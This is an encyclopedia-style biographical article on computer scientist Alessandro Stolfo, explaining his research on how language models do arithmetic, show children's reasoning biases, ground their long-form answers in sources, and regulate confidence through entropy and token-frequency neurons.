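# Alessandro Stolfo and his research on the inner workings of language models

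## Education, doctoral fellowship and first studies of mathematical reasoning

Alessandro Stolfo is a computer scientist who studies how large language models, the programs behind chatbots, work internally. His best-known papers examine how these models do arithmetic, regulate their confidence and follow instructions. He did most of this work as a doctoral student at ETH Zurich.

Stolfo earned his first degree, in computer engineering, at the Politecnico di Milano. According to his website, before his doctorate he completed a master's degree in data science at ETH Zurich and worked as a software engineer at Rethink-Resource. His doctoral adviser is Mrinmaya Sachan, a professor at ETH Zurich who works on language and reasoning. Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel co-advises him.

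A Cyber-Defence (CYD) Doctoral Fellowship has supported Stolfo's doctorate. EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, runs the fellowships with the Cyber-Defence Campus, with support from armasuisse Science and Technology, part of the Swiss defence procurement office. The programme began in 2020, according to EuroTech Universities' *14th call for applications for cyber defence campus fellowships*. According to EPFL's *CYD Doctoral Fellowships*, fellows currently receive a salary and research money for four years, with a possible fifth, and complete their thesis at the Campus under a professor at a Swiss university. Projects must be relevant to both security and data science.

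In the first year of his doctorate, Stolfo described his project in an interview, EPFL's *CYBER-DEFENCE FELLOWSHIPS* (2022). He wanted to find out what language models retain from their training data, when this threatens someone's privacy, and how to reduce the risk. A model trained on web pages might, for instance, reproduce a private address from one of them. He said large models had brought impressive gains, but "at the expense of interpretability and explainability", since it is harder to tell how a bigger model learns and what it keeps. He also thought researchers owed the public better guarantees for personal information. His career so far had taught him that research progress is "highly nonlinear", as weeks of work may yield nothing before a sudden breakthrough. His mentor at the Campus was Ljiljana Dolamic.

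Stolfo published on other subjects. An early paper, by Stolfo, Tanner, Gupta and Sachan (2022), is about coreference resolution, the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. They trained a neural system on the imperfect output of hand-written rules, with no human labels, and it beat the rule-based system by 3.7 points on a standard accuracy score. He then studied mathematical reasoning, and from 2023 the internal workings of models became his main subject. None of the six papers he lists on his website as selected publications is about privacy, but the fellowship continued, and he still credits it in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026).

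### How a language model computes an answer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, it picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation.

Nearly all current models are transformers, a design that processes text in a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector then passes through all the layers, and each layer adds its output to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and each token position has its own.

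A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions, while the MLP works on each position separately. The MLP's hidden units are called neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the residual stream, and that number determines how much of a fixed vector the neuron adds back to the stream. In the prompt "Mark has 12 trees. If he plants 13 more, the number of trees he will have is", both numbers appear before the last position, where the prediction is made. Attention has to carry information about them forward before anything at the last position can depend on both.

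After the final layer, the model converts the residual stream at the last position into logits, one score for each possible next token. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. If the model solves the problem correctly, "25" has the highest probability.

Researchers can study a language model in two broad ways. In a behavioural test, they change the prompt and record the effect on the answer. This works even on a model that a company offers only through a paid interface, and it can show that answers depend on irrelevant wording, but not which part of the model is responsible. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain the answer by the computations of the model's parts. Its main tool is the intervention, in which the researcher changes an internal value, such as the output of one MLP, while the model runs and checks whether the answer changes. Stolfo's first study of mathematical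 reasoning, in 2022, was behavioural. His 2023 study of arithmetic examined the models' internal mechanisms, and a 2024 study of children's biases returned to testing behaviour.

### Changing the numbers and the wording

By 2022 language models were scoring well on school maths problems, but researchers disagreed about whether the models had learned to work out the answers or had picked up shallow patterns in how people write such problems. Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022) proposed a quantitative way to distinguish the two in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*. Zhijing Jin was joint first author, and the paper appeared at ACL 2023, a leading conference on language processing.

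They treated a word problem as three ingredients: the numbers, the arithmetic operation, and the rest of the wording. Only the numbers and the operation determine the correct answer. So the researchers changed one ingredient at a time and watched the model's prediction. (They call these edits interventions too, in the sense of causal inference, but the edits touch only the prompt.)

If a problem about a school with 13 buildings of 10 classrooms each is changed to 65 buildings of 2 classrooms, the answer is still 130, so the model's prediction should not change. The *direct effect* of the numbers is how much it changes anyway, and a low value means the model is robust. If Ruby shares 35 candies among 5 friends instead of 87 among 29, the answer changes from 3 to 7, and the prediction should change too. The size of that change is the *total effect*, and a high value means the model is sensitive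 to changes in the correct answer. Both effects can also be measured for the text of a problem. A problem about cases of T-shirts and one about roller-coaster tickets can both come to 17 × 6, so switching between them measures the direct effect. Two other problems both use the numbers 23 and 6, but one requires subtraction and the other addition, so switching between them measures the total effect.

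The team measured movement in two ways. The simpler one counts how often the model's top answer changes. The other tracks confidence. Write *g* and *g′* for the correct answers before and after the edit, and *P* and *P′* for the model's probabilities before and after. The relative change in confidence is then

½ × [ (P(g) − P′(g)) / P′(g) + (P′(g′) − P(g′)) / P(g′) ].

The gap between the two effects is what matters, because neither means much alone. A model that guessed at random would change its answer nearly every time, whether or not it should, and so would look very sensitive.

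The test problems came from 437 templates with two numbers and 307 with three, taken from public datasets, with answers limited to whole numbers up to 300. The team ran thirteen models of the GPT type, from a compressed GPT-2 to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 Davinci models. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets.)

Among models not trained to follow instructions, larger ones were more sensitive but not more robust. The total effect of the numbers on confidence was 30 times the direct effect in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and 1,000 times in GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion. Yet these models' top answers changed almost as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it changed. The top answer is probably the more reliable measure, because the confidence formula divides by a probability that can be close to zero and so easily produces very large ratios.

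The instruction-trained Davinci models did far better. For Davinci-003, the total and direct effects on the top answer differed by 84% for changes of numbers and 76% for changes of text. Most of this advantage disappeared on problems with three numbers. The direct effect of the numbers on Davinci-003's answers rose from 0.17 to 0.87, meaning that new numbers changed the model's answer 87% of the time even though the correct answer stayed the same.

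OpenAI had not published the details of Davinci's training, so it is hard to say what made the model better. Stolfo and colleagues looked for clues in the open LLaMA models. There the gap grew with model size, but Alpaca, an instruction-trained version of the smallest LLaMA, barely improved on the original (9.5% against 9.0%). Alpaca's training instructions covered topics such as email and social media, so this result is only weak evidence about the effect of training on reasoning. The team also acknowledged that the models might have been trained on the public test problems, and that limited access to GPT-3 forced them to approximate some of its results. The models date from 2019 to 2023, so the figures shouldn't be taken to describe current models, although the method carries over more easily.

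### Do models make children's mistakes?

Some researchers had begun to use language models as stand-ins for pupils, which makes sense only if the same things are difficult for both. Opedal, Stolfo and colleagues (2024) tested language models for three effects that psychologists had established in children, in *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving*. Andreas Opedal and Stolfo were joint first authors, and the study appeared at ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

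Each effect belongs to a different stage of solving a word problem:

- **Consistency bias** (understanding the text). "Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice" suggests subtraction, which is what finding Bob's number requires. "Alice has 3 more apples than Bob" states the same fact, but "more" suggests addition. Children find the second version harder.
- **Transfer versus comparison bias** (planning the solution). Children find it easier to work out what Alice has left after giving away 3 apples than to compare her apples with Bob's, even when the sum is identical.
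- **Carry effect** (doing the sum). 22 − 3 is harder than 5 − 3, because it involves borrowing from the tens column.

To avoid problems that might have been in the models' training data, the team generated new ones. A program sampled a logical skeleton, filled in names, objects and numbers, and turned the result into sentences using hand-written templates. GPT-3.5 Turbo then corrected the grammar. It occasionally rewrote an inconsistent statement as a consistent one, which was already a hint of the bias, and the team filtered those cases out. Each test used 500 matched pairs of problems. The team tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and several versions of LLaMA2, Mistral and Mixtral. Most models answered both directly and with a chain-of-thought prompt, which asked them to think step by step, for a total of 23 combinations of model and prompt.

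Consistency bias was statistically significant in 20 of the 23 combinations, and transfer versus comparison bias in all but two. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy and in most cases widened the gap. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of the models with step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Consistent / inconsistent | Transfer / comparison | No carry / carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 61.8 / 33.6 | 83.4 / 52.0 | 78.6 / 75.6 |
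| LLaMA2 70B Chat | 82.8 / 61.4 | 99.0 / 76.2 | 97.0 / 95.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89.2 / 87.8 | 97.0 / 93.0 | 97.8 / 98.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.4 / 72.4 | 99.2 / 91.4 | 99.6 / 99.6 |

The carry effect did not appear. Only one of the 23 tests was significant after correction for the number of tests. It must be the one with the smallest p-value, LLaMA2 7B with step-by-step reasoning, where the model did 5.6 points *better* on problems with a carry.

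Opedal, Stolfo and colleagues think the training data is the likeliest explanation. Adults have weaker forms of these biases, and adults write the word problems that models learn from. In three public collections, the team counted 15 consistent formulations and 3 inconsistent ones, and an estimated 260 transfer problems and 18 comparison problems. These counts fit the explanation, though 15 against 3 is weak evidence and nobody outside the companies knows what the models were trained on. Psychologists trace the carry effect partly to the limits of human working memory. The models may not show it because transformers do sums in a way that has no such limit, but no behavioural test could settle that.

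The team compared the direction of the effects with earlier findings on children, but didn't test any children on the new problems, which were all in English. A later survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), still counts human-like biases among the causes of models' errors. By contrast, *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the old errors on classic tests of cognitive bias, and suggests that they may simply recognise familiar questions. Because those tests differ from freshly generated word problems, the result doesn't show whether the two biases persist in today's models.

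### Oracle Labs and the study of groundedness

In the summer of 2023 Stolfo was an intern in the Machine Learning Research Group at Oracle Labs in Burlington, Massachusetts, where he worked with Ari Kobren. He did some of the work for *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation* (Stolfo, 2024) there, according to a footnote in the paper. He is the sole author, and he thanks Kobren for feedback and guidance throughout the project.

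In this paper, Stolfo studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. This is supposed to keep the model from making things up. He checked each sentence the model generated and counted it as grounded if at least one document supported it, either from the prompt or from the five closest matches in a search of the model's training data. A second model judged whether a document supported a sentence, and human annotators who reviewed 100 cases agreed with its judgments 82% of the time. The search of training data makes this paper closer than the others to the fellowship's original question of what models retain, although its focus is fabrication.

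He tested four families of open models on three sets of questions. With Pythia, a 12-billion-parameter model, about 44% of all sentences had support in either source. Even in answers that contained at least one correct item, nearly half of the sentences had no support in either source. For example, the model's answer to a question about which bodies of water surround Cabo San Lucas included correct names, but then wrongly connected the Pacific to the Atlantic "via the Gulf of California". An evaluation based only on the right names would count that answer as at least partly correct.

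Larger models did better, but even with Falcon 180B, the largest he tested, about 25% of the output containing correct answers was ungrounded. On two of the three question sets, Stolfo gave the models the documents that contained the answer, so poor retrieval can't fully explain the problem. Instruction training helped, as did beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations and chooses the most probable. Beam search helped partly because it led the models to copy longer stretches from the documents.

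The figures for ungrounded text are probably somewhat too high. A sentence that combines facts from two documents is counted as ungrounded if neither document supports all of it. For Falcon and another model family, MPT, Stolfo searched C4, a public collection of web text. C4 makes up only about 60% of MPT's training data and only resembles Falcon's, so some of the "ungrounded" sentences may have had a source that he could not search.

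## Locating arithmetic inside language models

After testing how models' answers respond to changes in a problem, Stolfo studied the parts of the model that produce the answers. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) looked for the components that matter when a model answers a question such as "What is the product of 11 and 17?" They presented the work at EMNLP, a major language processing conference.

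### Copying values between two questions

The experiment uses pairs of questions that differ only in their numbers (the operands), for example "What is the sum of 11 and 7?" and "What is the sum of 20 and 15?" The correct answers are *r* and *r′*, here 18 and 35.

1. The researchers run the model on the first question and store the output of every attention block and every MLP at every token position.
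2. They run it on the second question and note the probabilities it gives to *r* and *r′*.
3. They run the second question again, but overwrite one component's output at one position with the value stored from the first question. The rest of the model computes as usual from there.
4. They measure how much probability has moved from *r′* to *r*.

If the component carries information that matters to the answer, the model shifts towards 18, even though the numbers in its prompt are still 20 and 15. Otherwise, its answer barely changes.

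The size of this shift is the component's *indirect effect* (IE). With P for the probabilities before the overwrite and P* for those after it,

IE = ½ × [ (P*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P*(r′)) / P*(r′) ].

If P(r) rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and P(r′) falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the first term is 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 and the second is 0.2 / 0.2 = 1, so the effect is 1.5. The formula has the same form as the confidence measure in Stolfo's 2022 study, and it too can produce huge ratios when a probability is tiny. The team repeated the measurements with differences in log probability, which are less prone to this problem, and found the same important sites.

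Most of the experiments used GPT-J. For each of the four basic operations, the team used six phrasings and generated 50 pairs of questions for each. The numbers ran from 1 to 300, because GPT-J's vocabulary has a single token for each of these and the formula needs one probability per answer. Two solved examples preceded each question. Even so, GPT-J answered only 67.8% of all the questions correctly, and 40.8% of the division questions.

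Overwriting had a large effect in only a few places. One was the first-layer MLP at the positions of the two operands, as expected, since the questions differ there. The others were attention in layers 11–18 and the MLPs around layer 20 of GPT-J's 28, all at the last token position. From this, the researchers proposed that early layers process the operands and the operator at their positions in the prompt, attention carries the information to the last position, and the mid-to-late MLPs there compute the result and add it to the residual stream. When the team kept the operands and changed the operator, say from "sum" to "product", the same late sites had large effects.

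### Separating the result from the operands

The large effect at the late MLPs could mean that they produce the result or only that they pass the operands on, because the operands and the result change together in these pairs. To separate the two explanations, the team ran a control with pairs that have different operands but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A component that carries the operands should still have an effect here, while one that carries the result should have very little, because the overwrite replaces 32 with 32.

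The same attention layers had the largest effect in both conditions, which fits the idea that attention carries the operands, but the late MLPs lost most of their effect. To measure this, the team summed log(IE + 1) over the MLPs in the second half of the network at the last position, then divided by the same sum over all MLPs and positions. The table gives this share for each model.

| Model | Result changes | Result stays the same |
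|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-J, numbers written as words | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| LLaMA 7B | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| Goat (LLaMA with extra training on arithmetic) | 33.5% | 7.4% |

The shares are more informative than the raw effects because every effect shrinks when *r* and *r′* are the same number, as the two terms of the formula then partly cancel. LLaMA's vocabulary splits numbers into digits, which limited the tests of that model to single-digit results.

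In GPT-J, the MLPs in layers 19 and 20 had the largest effect when the result changed. In the control, where the operands changed but the result did not, the MLPs in layers 14–18 had the largest effect.

The team also tested whether the late MLPs matter for any question with a number as its answer, or for any question at all. They asked GPT-J how many of one item Paul has, after a sentence that gave the number, and the late MLPs' share was 8.7%. For factual questions, such as which country Paris is the capital of, the share was 4.2%, and the largest effects were in early layers at the position of the subject ("Paris").

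The team then ranked the 4,096 numbers in the output of layer 19's MLP by their effect on each task, and compared the top 400 across tasks. (The paper calls these numbers neurons, although they are the MLP's outputs, not its hidden units.) The overlap was 50% between sums in digits and sums in words, 22–23% between arithmetic and number retrieval, and 9–10% between arithmetic and facts, which is about what two random rankings would share (9.8%). The researchers point out that the comparison ignores the size of each effect, but the result suggests that different tasks use different parts of the same layer.

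Questions with three operands, such as the difference between one number and the ratio of two others, were mostly too hard for these models. Pythia 2.8B got 0.9% of them right, and its late MLPs had little effect except in the last layer. The team trained it further on 1,000 sets of operands for each of 29 question types. Accuracy rose to 39.7%, and the late MLPs' share of the effect rose from 13.5% to 24.7%. That share was only 13.6% when the result stayed the same. The late MLPs' role therefore seems to develop as a model learns the task, though the evidence comes from one model that still got most questions wrong.

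Stolfo and colleagues acknowledged that they had studied only four operations, in artificial questions rather than realistic word problems. They had also treated each attention block as a whole, although a block consists of several heads that can each move different information. A larger limitation is that locating a computation does not reveal its algorithm. The late MLPs might look up memorised sums, add column by column or combine rough estimates, and the copying experiment could give much the same result in each case.

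### From location to algorithm

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, including Belinkov, tried to close this gap in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), and thanked Stolfo for feedback. Using the same indirect-effect formula, they searched Llama 3 8B for its arithmetic circuit, the small set of components that accounts for most of its arithmetic performance, and found the same overall route. They then ablated everything outside the circuit by fixing each component at its average value. The circuit alone preserved 96% of the model's performance, by a measure based on the logit of the correct answer.

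Nikankin and colleagues next examined the hidden neurons of the late MLPs. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for correct arithmetic, and many of them followed simple rules. One neuron, for example, activates strongly when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, as in "226 − 68 =", and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to an even first operand, to a pattern of digits or to two equal operands. No single rule yields 158, but many rules each raise its logit a little, and together they put it ahead of the alternatives. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". On their account, the model neither follows a general procedure, like the column subtraction that children learn, nor has memorized each answer separately.

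An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule. Ablating the neurons behind one rule hurt accuracy more on sums the rule applied to than on others. Accuracy fell by only 29% on average, from a starting point of 95%, which makes sense if several rules support each answer. When the researchers instead ablated neurons from all the rules that applied to a given sum, accuracy fell much further than when they ablated the same number of neurons from other rules.

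The account is weaker on why models make mistakes. On average, more neurons applied to the sums the model got wrong than to those it got right, although the researchers had suspected that too few rules might apply to the wrong ones. The neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support in those cases. People identified the rule types by looking at plots of neuron activity, so the types may reflect human ideas of what a rule looks like. The study covered only models with single tokens for multi-digit numbers, and a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently.

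In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) propose a mechanism closer to a real algorithm, in which addition resembles turning the hand of a clock. They found that three models represent a number as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a line that tracks the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle that repeats every 10, the numbers 7 and 17 share a position, so the circle records the last digit.

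In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9–14 bring the two operands' helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14–18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19–27 turn it into logits. The 2023 control used a quite different method and showed the same boundary between layers 18 and 19, which is good support for the location. In that control, layers 14–18 mattered most when only the operands changed, and layers 19 and 20 mattered most when the result changed.

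Kantamneni and Tegmark's work doesn't settle which algorithm the models use. They could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one, and the helix for the sum mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B. They accept that the clock may be one method among several. The clock and heuristic accounts may also overlap, since a neuron that responds to even numbers can be described as either a "heuristic" or a wave with period 2.

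Other work has narrowed down when the information moves. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, replaced each token's internal values in the early layers with an average over many prompts containing that token. This removes whatever the token has picked up from its neighbours. Llama 3 8B could add three numbers with nearly half of its layers treated this way and only two layers of attention after that to bring information to the last position. It still solved 99.5% of the problems that the intact model could solve. So the early layers can process each operand separately, and the model doesn't need to add the first two numbers before it reaches the third. The same restrictions worked less well for two-number multiplication (71%) and badly for problems of the form A − B + C (31%).

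In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) found a similarly sharp boundary in the same model. Removing attention from layer 18 onwards left accuracy at 99.9% or higher on three-digit sums that the model normally gets right. Removing it from layer 17 onwards cut accuracy to about zero.

The 2023 paper left out word problems. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) compared them with bare equations and Python code in three Llama 3 models. A small set of neurons was important in all three formats. Llama 3 8B sometimes solved a problem as code or as a word problem but failed on it as an equation. Copying the shared neurons' values from the successful run into the failed one fixed more than 97% of these failures for addition and subtraction, and 80–85% for multiplication. Copying the values of random neurons fixed almost none.

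Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share one circuit, which is sometimes in the wrong state. However, if these neurons write the answer, repairing a wrong run by copying in their values from a correct one may simply copy the answer, without explaining what went wrong earlier in the model. The neurons' roles also varied somewhat between formats. On average, only 31% of the shared neurons fell into exactly the same rule types in all three.

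These studies agree well on where the result appears but much less on how the model computes it. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) says that a unified understanding "remains open". Nearly all the evidence comes from open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, doing short sums in a single step.

Stolfo also co-authored *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing such methods that includes an arithmetic task modelled on the one in his 2023 paper. On this benchmark, sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's internal values as combinations of a few active units, were no better than the unprocessed values for finding where the model represents a given concept.

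### Detecting mistakes from internal values

The 2023 paper ended by suggesting that researchers might use a model's internal values to judge whether its answers are true and to correct them. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tried this for addition in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*. The paper appeared at EMNLP 2025, with Yucheng Sun and Stolfo as joint first authors.

Their main tool was the probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal values. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, sums of two three-digit numbers and recorded the residual stream at the equals sign, just before the answer. Gemma reads and writes numbers one digit at a time, so the probes had to predict only the hundreds digit. This missed very few errors, since all but one of the 3,329 errors the team found in about 320,000 sums had the wrong hundreds digit.

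The team used separate probes to predict the digit that Gemma was about to write and the correct digit, and tried several designs. A linear probe, which models the digits as points along a line, did badly in every layer. A circular probe did about as well as a small neural network. The circular probe projects the residual stream onto a plane and measures the resulting point's angle θ, so that the predicted digit is 10θ / 2π. In the last few layers, the better probes predicted Gemma's own digit about 92% of the time and the correct digit more than 90% of the time, on a test set that included many sums that Gemma got wrong.

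A probe that finds the right answer in Gemma's residual stream when the model's output is wrong might be reading the two operands and adding them itself. To check this, Sun and colleagues trained probes to read the operands at layer 5, and these were 88–100% accurate depending on the digit. Yet probes for the correct answer worked well only in much later layers, which is evidence against the probes doing all the addition themselves. The team concludes that the residual stream probably contains partial, noisy information about the right answer, which the probe learns to clean up.

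An error detector can then compare the outputs of the two probes and flag an error if they disagree. A single classifier trained to separate right answers from wrong ones also works. Most detectors were more than 90% accurate, and some came close to 95%, on a set where guessing would score 50%. The results were similar for subtraction and for Phi-3, a Microsoft model.

These figures would be less impressive in ordinary use, because Gemma gets only about 1% of such sums wrong. In 10,000 sums, a detector that is right 95% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers would catch about 99 of the 104 errors, but it would also wrongly flag about 495 correct answers.

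The team next tested the detectors on written-out reasoning. They took addition-only word problems from GSM8K, a public collection of school maths problems, replaced the numbers with three-digit ones, and had Gemma write each step as an equation. Detectors trained only on bare sums were about 85% accurate, nearly as accurate as detectors trained on the reasoning. When Gemma reasoned in ordinary sentences, the best detector was 72% accurate; the baseline was again 50%.

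To correct errors, the team used a detector trained on bare sums. When it flagged a step, they added a message such as "That step looks suspicious. Let's re-do just this step:" and had Gemma complete the equation again. The detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. With the best messages, Gemma corrected 21 of the wrong steps (11.8%) and left all 22 correct ones unchanged. A blunter message, which called the step "definitely wrong", fixed fewer errors and made one correct step wrong. Finding errors was much easier than getting Gemma to fix them, and 22 correct steps are a small sample for judging the risk of introducing new errors.

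It is also unclear how well simple probes work on harder mathematics. For a competition on olympiad-level problems, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a model that had solved a problem would also solve altered versions of it (*AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, 2026). The probe was right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 69% for a method based on the model's confidence as it wrote out its reasoning. These were only the organisers' baselines, and predicting robustness is a different task from spotting a wrong sum.

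## MATS and the neurons that regulate confidence

In November 2023, a month before his arithmetic paper appeared at EMNLP, Stolfo joined MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme in which experienced researchers supervise AI safety projects. His mentor was Neel Nanda, a specialist in mechanistic interpretability. Stolfo and his co-authors had already thanked Nanda in the arithmetic paper.

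Stolfo was at MATS on 22 November 2023, according to his website, which fits the programme's fifth cohort. In a retrospective on that cohort, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues write that Nanda's month of remote training began on 20 November and ended with a research sprint in pairs. Nanda chose 10 of the 30 trainees for the research phase, mainly based on the sprint, and it ran from 8 January to 15 March 2024. Pairs who were accepted continued their sprint projects. The cohort had 63 fellows across all mentors, according to MATS.

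At MATS, Stolfo co-led a study of how language models regulate their confidence with Ben Wu of the University of Sheffield. The resulting paper, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024), appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The two ran the experiments and did most of the writing. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Stolfo proposed its main causal test, ran most of the experiments on how the neurons work and searched for them in several models. Wu checked the robustness of the findings and led the study of repeated text. Wes Gurnee gave detailed feedback throughout, Belinkov, Sachan and Xingyi Song advised on the experiments and their presentation, and Nanda supervised. Gurnee, then at MIT, had been in an earlier cohort under Nanda and now works at Anthropic, according to MATS's *Wes Gurnee*.

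The Long-Term Future Fund supported Stolfo and Wu, and armasuisse continued to support Stolfo through his doctoral fellowship. Wu also had a British doctoral training grant, and Belinkov had grants from the Israel Science Foundation, the Azrieli Foundation and Open Philanthropy. Innovate UK and the European Union funded the project too.

### Large weights with little visible effect

After the last layer, the model computes the logits by multiplying the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. A neuron in the last layer can't influence any later layers, so one would expect it to affect the output only by raising the logits of some tokens relative to others.

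Shahar Katz and Belinkov noticed in 2023 that a few last-layer neurons in GPT-2 models don't fit this picture. These neurons add unusually long vectors to the residual stream, but the vectors hardly interact with the unembedding matrix. Katz and Belinkov speculated that the neurons add a constant bias to the residual stream. Gurnee, Nanda and others independently found the same neurons and named them entropy neurons, because artificially raising their activation changed the entropy of the model's predictions more than doing the same to other neurons. It was unclear how this worked, and why the weights were so large, since training penalises large weights and tends to shrink those that don't help.

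To find these neurons, Stolfo and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each neuron's vector and every row of the unembedding matrix, then took the variance across tokens. A variance near zero means the neuron shifts all the logits by about the same amount. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so such a neuron should have almost no direct effect on them.

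It can still act through LayerNorm, a step that rescales the residual stream just before the unembedding. Leaving out some learned constants, if *x* is the residual stream and *W* the unembedding matrix,

logits = W × (x − mean(x)) / sd(x),

where sd is the standard deviation of the vector's entries. Suppose a neuron makes *x* longer in a direction that *W* almost ignores. The top of the fraction contributes the same to the logits as before, but the bottom has grown, so all the logits shrink by the same factor.

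If three tokens have logits 4, 2 and 0, the first has a probability of about 0.87. If LayerNorm divides by twice as much, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the first token's probability falls to about 0.67. The tokens stay in the same order, but the entropy nearly doubles, from 0.44 to 0.83 (using natural logarithms).

GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, which the unembedding matrix turns into 50,257 logits. The team used singular value decomposition to split the matrix into 768 independent directions and measure how strongly each one affects the logits. The effect drops almost to zero for roughly the weakest dozen. The team calls these directions an effective null space, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively into it.

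### Total and direct effects

To test the explanation, the team ablated one neuron at a time and measured how much the model's loss changed. (The loss is low when the model gives the actual next token a high probability.) They did this twice. The first time, LayerNorm could respond as usual, which gives the neuron's *total effect*. The second time, they held LayerNorm's divisor at its original value, which leaves only the *direct effect*. The share of the effect that passes through LayerNorm is then

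1 − direct effect / total effect.

The direct and total effects were about equal for 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small but differed greatly for the six entropy neurons, where the direct effect was sometimes only a small fraction of the total. Treating LayerNorm's divisor as a constant, a common shortcut in interpretability, would have missed most of what these neurons do.

The researchers found entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small and Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, though their strength varied. LayerNorm accounted for about 80% of the neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma, so the neurons in those two families must also work more directly.

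Training methods may explain part of the difference. Two versions of Pythia 160M differ only in whether they were trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some internal values during training. The unembedding matrix of the version trained with dropout has a more pronounced null space, so Stolfo and colleagues suspect that dropout encourages entropy neurons. However, the comparison covered only one pair of models and did not examine the neurons themselves.

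By making GPT-2 Small less confident, one of its strongest entropy neurons slightly raises the loss on most predictions but greatly lowers it on a few. The team studied this neuron, number 2378 in layer 11, the last layer, by clipping it, which meant cutting its activation back to the average whenever it rose above that. Clipping lowered the loss slightly where the model had been right and raised it where the model had been confidently wrong. In one text, the model strongly predicted that "Mes" would continue as "otherapy", which was wrong, and the neuron's activity reduced the loss from that mistake.

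### Neurons that follow token frequencies

When the context gives a language model little information, a reasonable guess is to predict each token as often as it occurs in text generally. Pythia 410M comes close to this. The researchers counted how often each token occurs in its public training data and found that the higher the entropy of the model's predictions, the closer they were to these frequencies.

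They then looked for neurons that control this distance. They took the logarithm of each token's frequency and subtracted the average, which gave a direction in the space of logits. Moving along it raises the logits of common tokens and lowers those of rare ones. The team ablated a neuron, restored the logits along this direction to their original value, and checked how much of the neuron's effect was left. For a few neurons, much of it disappeared. They called these token frequency neurons and also found them in Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small, though in GPT-2 Small the entropy neurons had more influence on the distance from the frequencies.

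Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. This is surprising because the model's predictions move closer to the token frequencies and become less confident when the neuron is more active, which one would expect from a neuron that promotes common tokens. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model on average predicts common tokens even more often than they occur. If a word made up 5% of all text and the model gave it a probability of 8%, lowering that probability would bring it closer to the word's actual frequency.

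In text that repeats itself, the same neuron had the opposite effect on confidence, and clipping it raised the entropy. This makes it hard to give the neuron a single role.

### Repeated text

Names and phrases often recur within a text, and a model can usually predict the rest of a phrase it has already seen. Induction heads do much of this work. These are attention heads that, at a token A, look back to the token B that followed A the last time, and predict B again. (Stolfo returned to them in a 2025 paper on how they emerge.)

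Wu's part of the study used passages of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact copy of itself. During the repeat, GPT-2 Small's loss and entropy both dropped sharply, as expected, and the activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed a lot. The team then clipped each neuron's activation to its average over the original passage. Clipping neuron 2378 cut the entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence when the model was most confident. Clipping two other neurons raised the entropy slightly.

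Exact copies of 100 tokens are unusual in text, so the team also ran the test on 1,000 natural passages containing a repeated sequence of six tokens. Clipping the neuron cut the entropy by up to 20% in these passages. Another neuron, 2870, was active mainly at the start of a repetition. Lower confidence makes the most sense there, because a second "Mr." in a text about Mr. Smith may introduce somebody else.

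The team tested whether induction heads drive the entropy neurons by forcing the heads to attend only to the first token of the text, where inactive heads tend to attend. Disabling a single head in layer 5 this way cut neuron 2378's average activation from about 9 to 4. Disabling two more heads brought the activation close to its level in the first copy.

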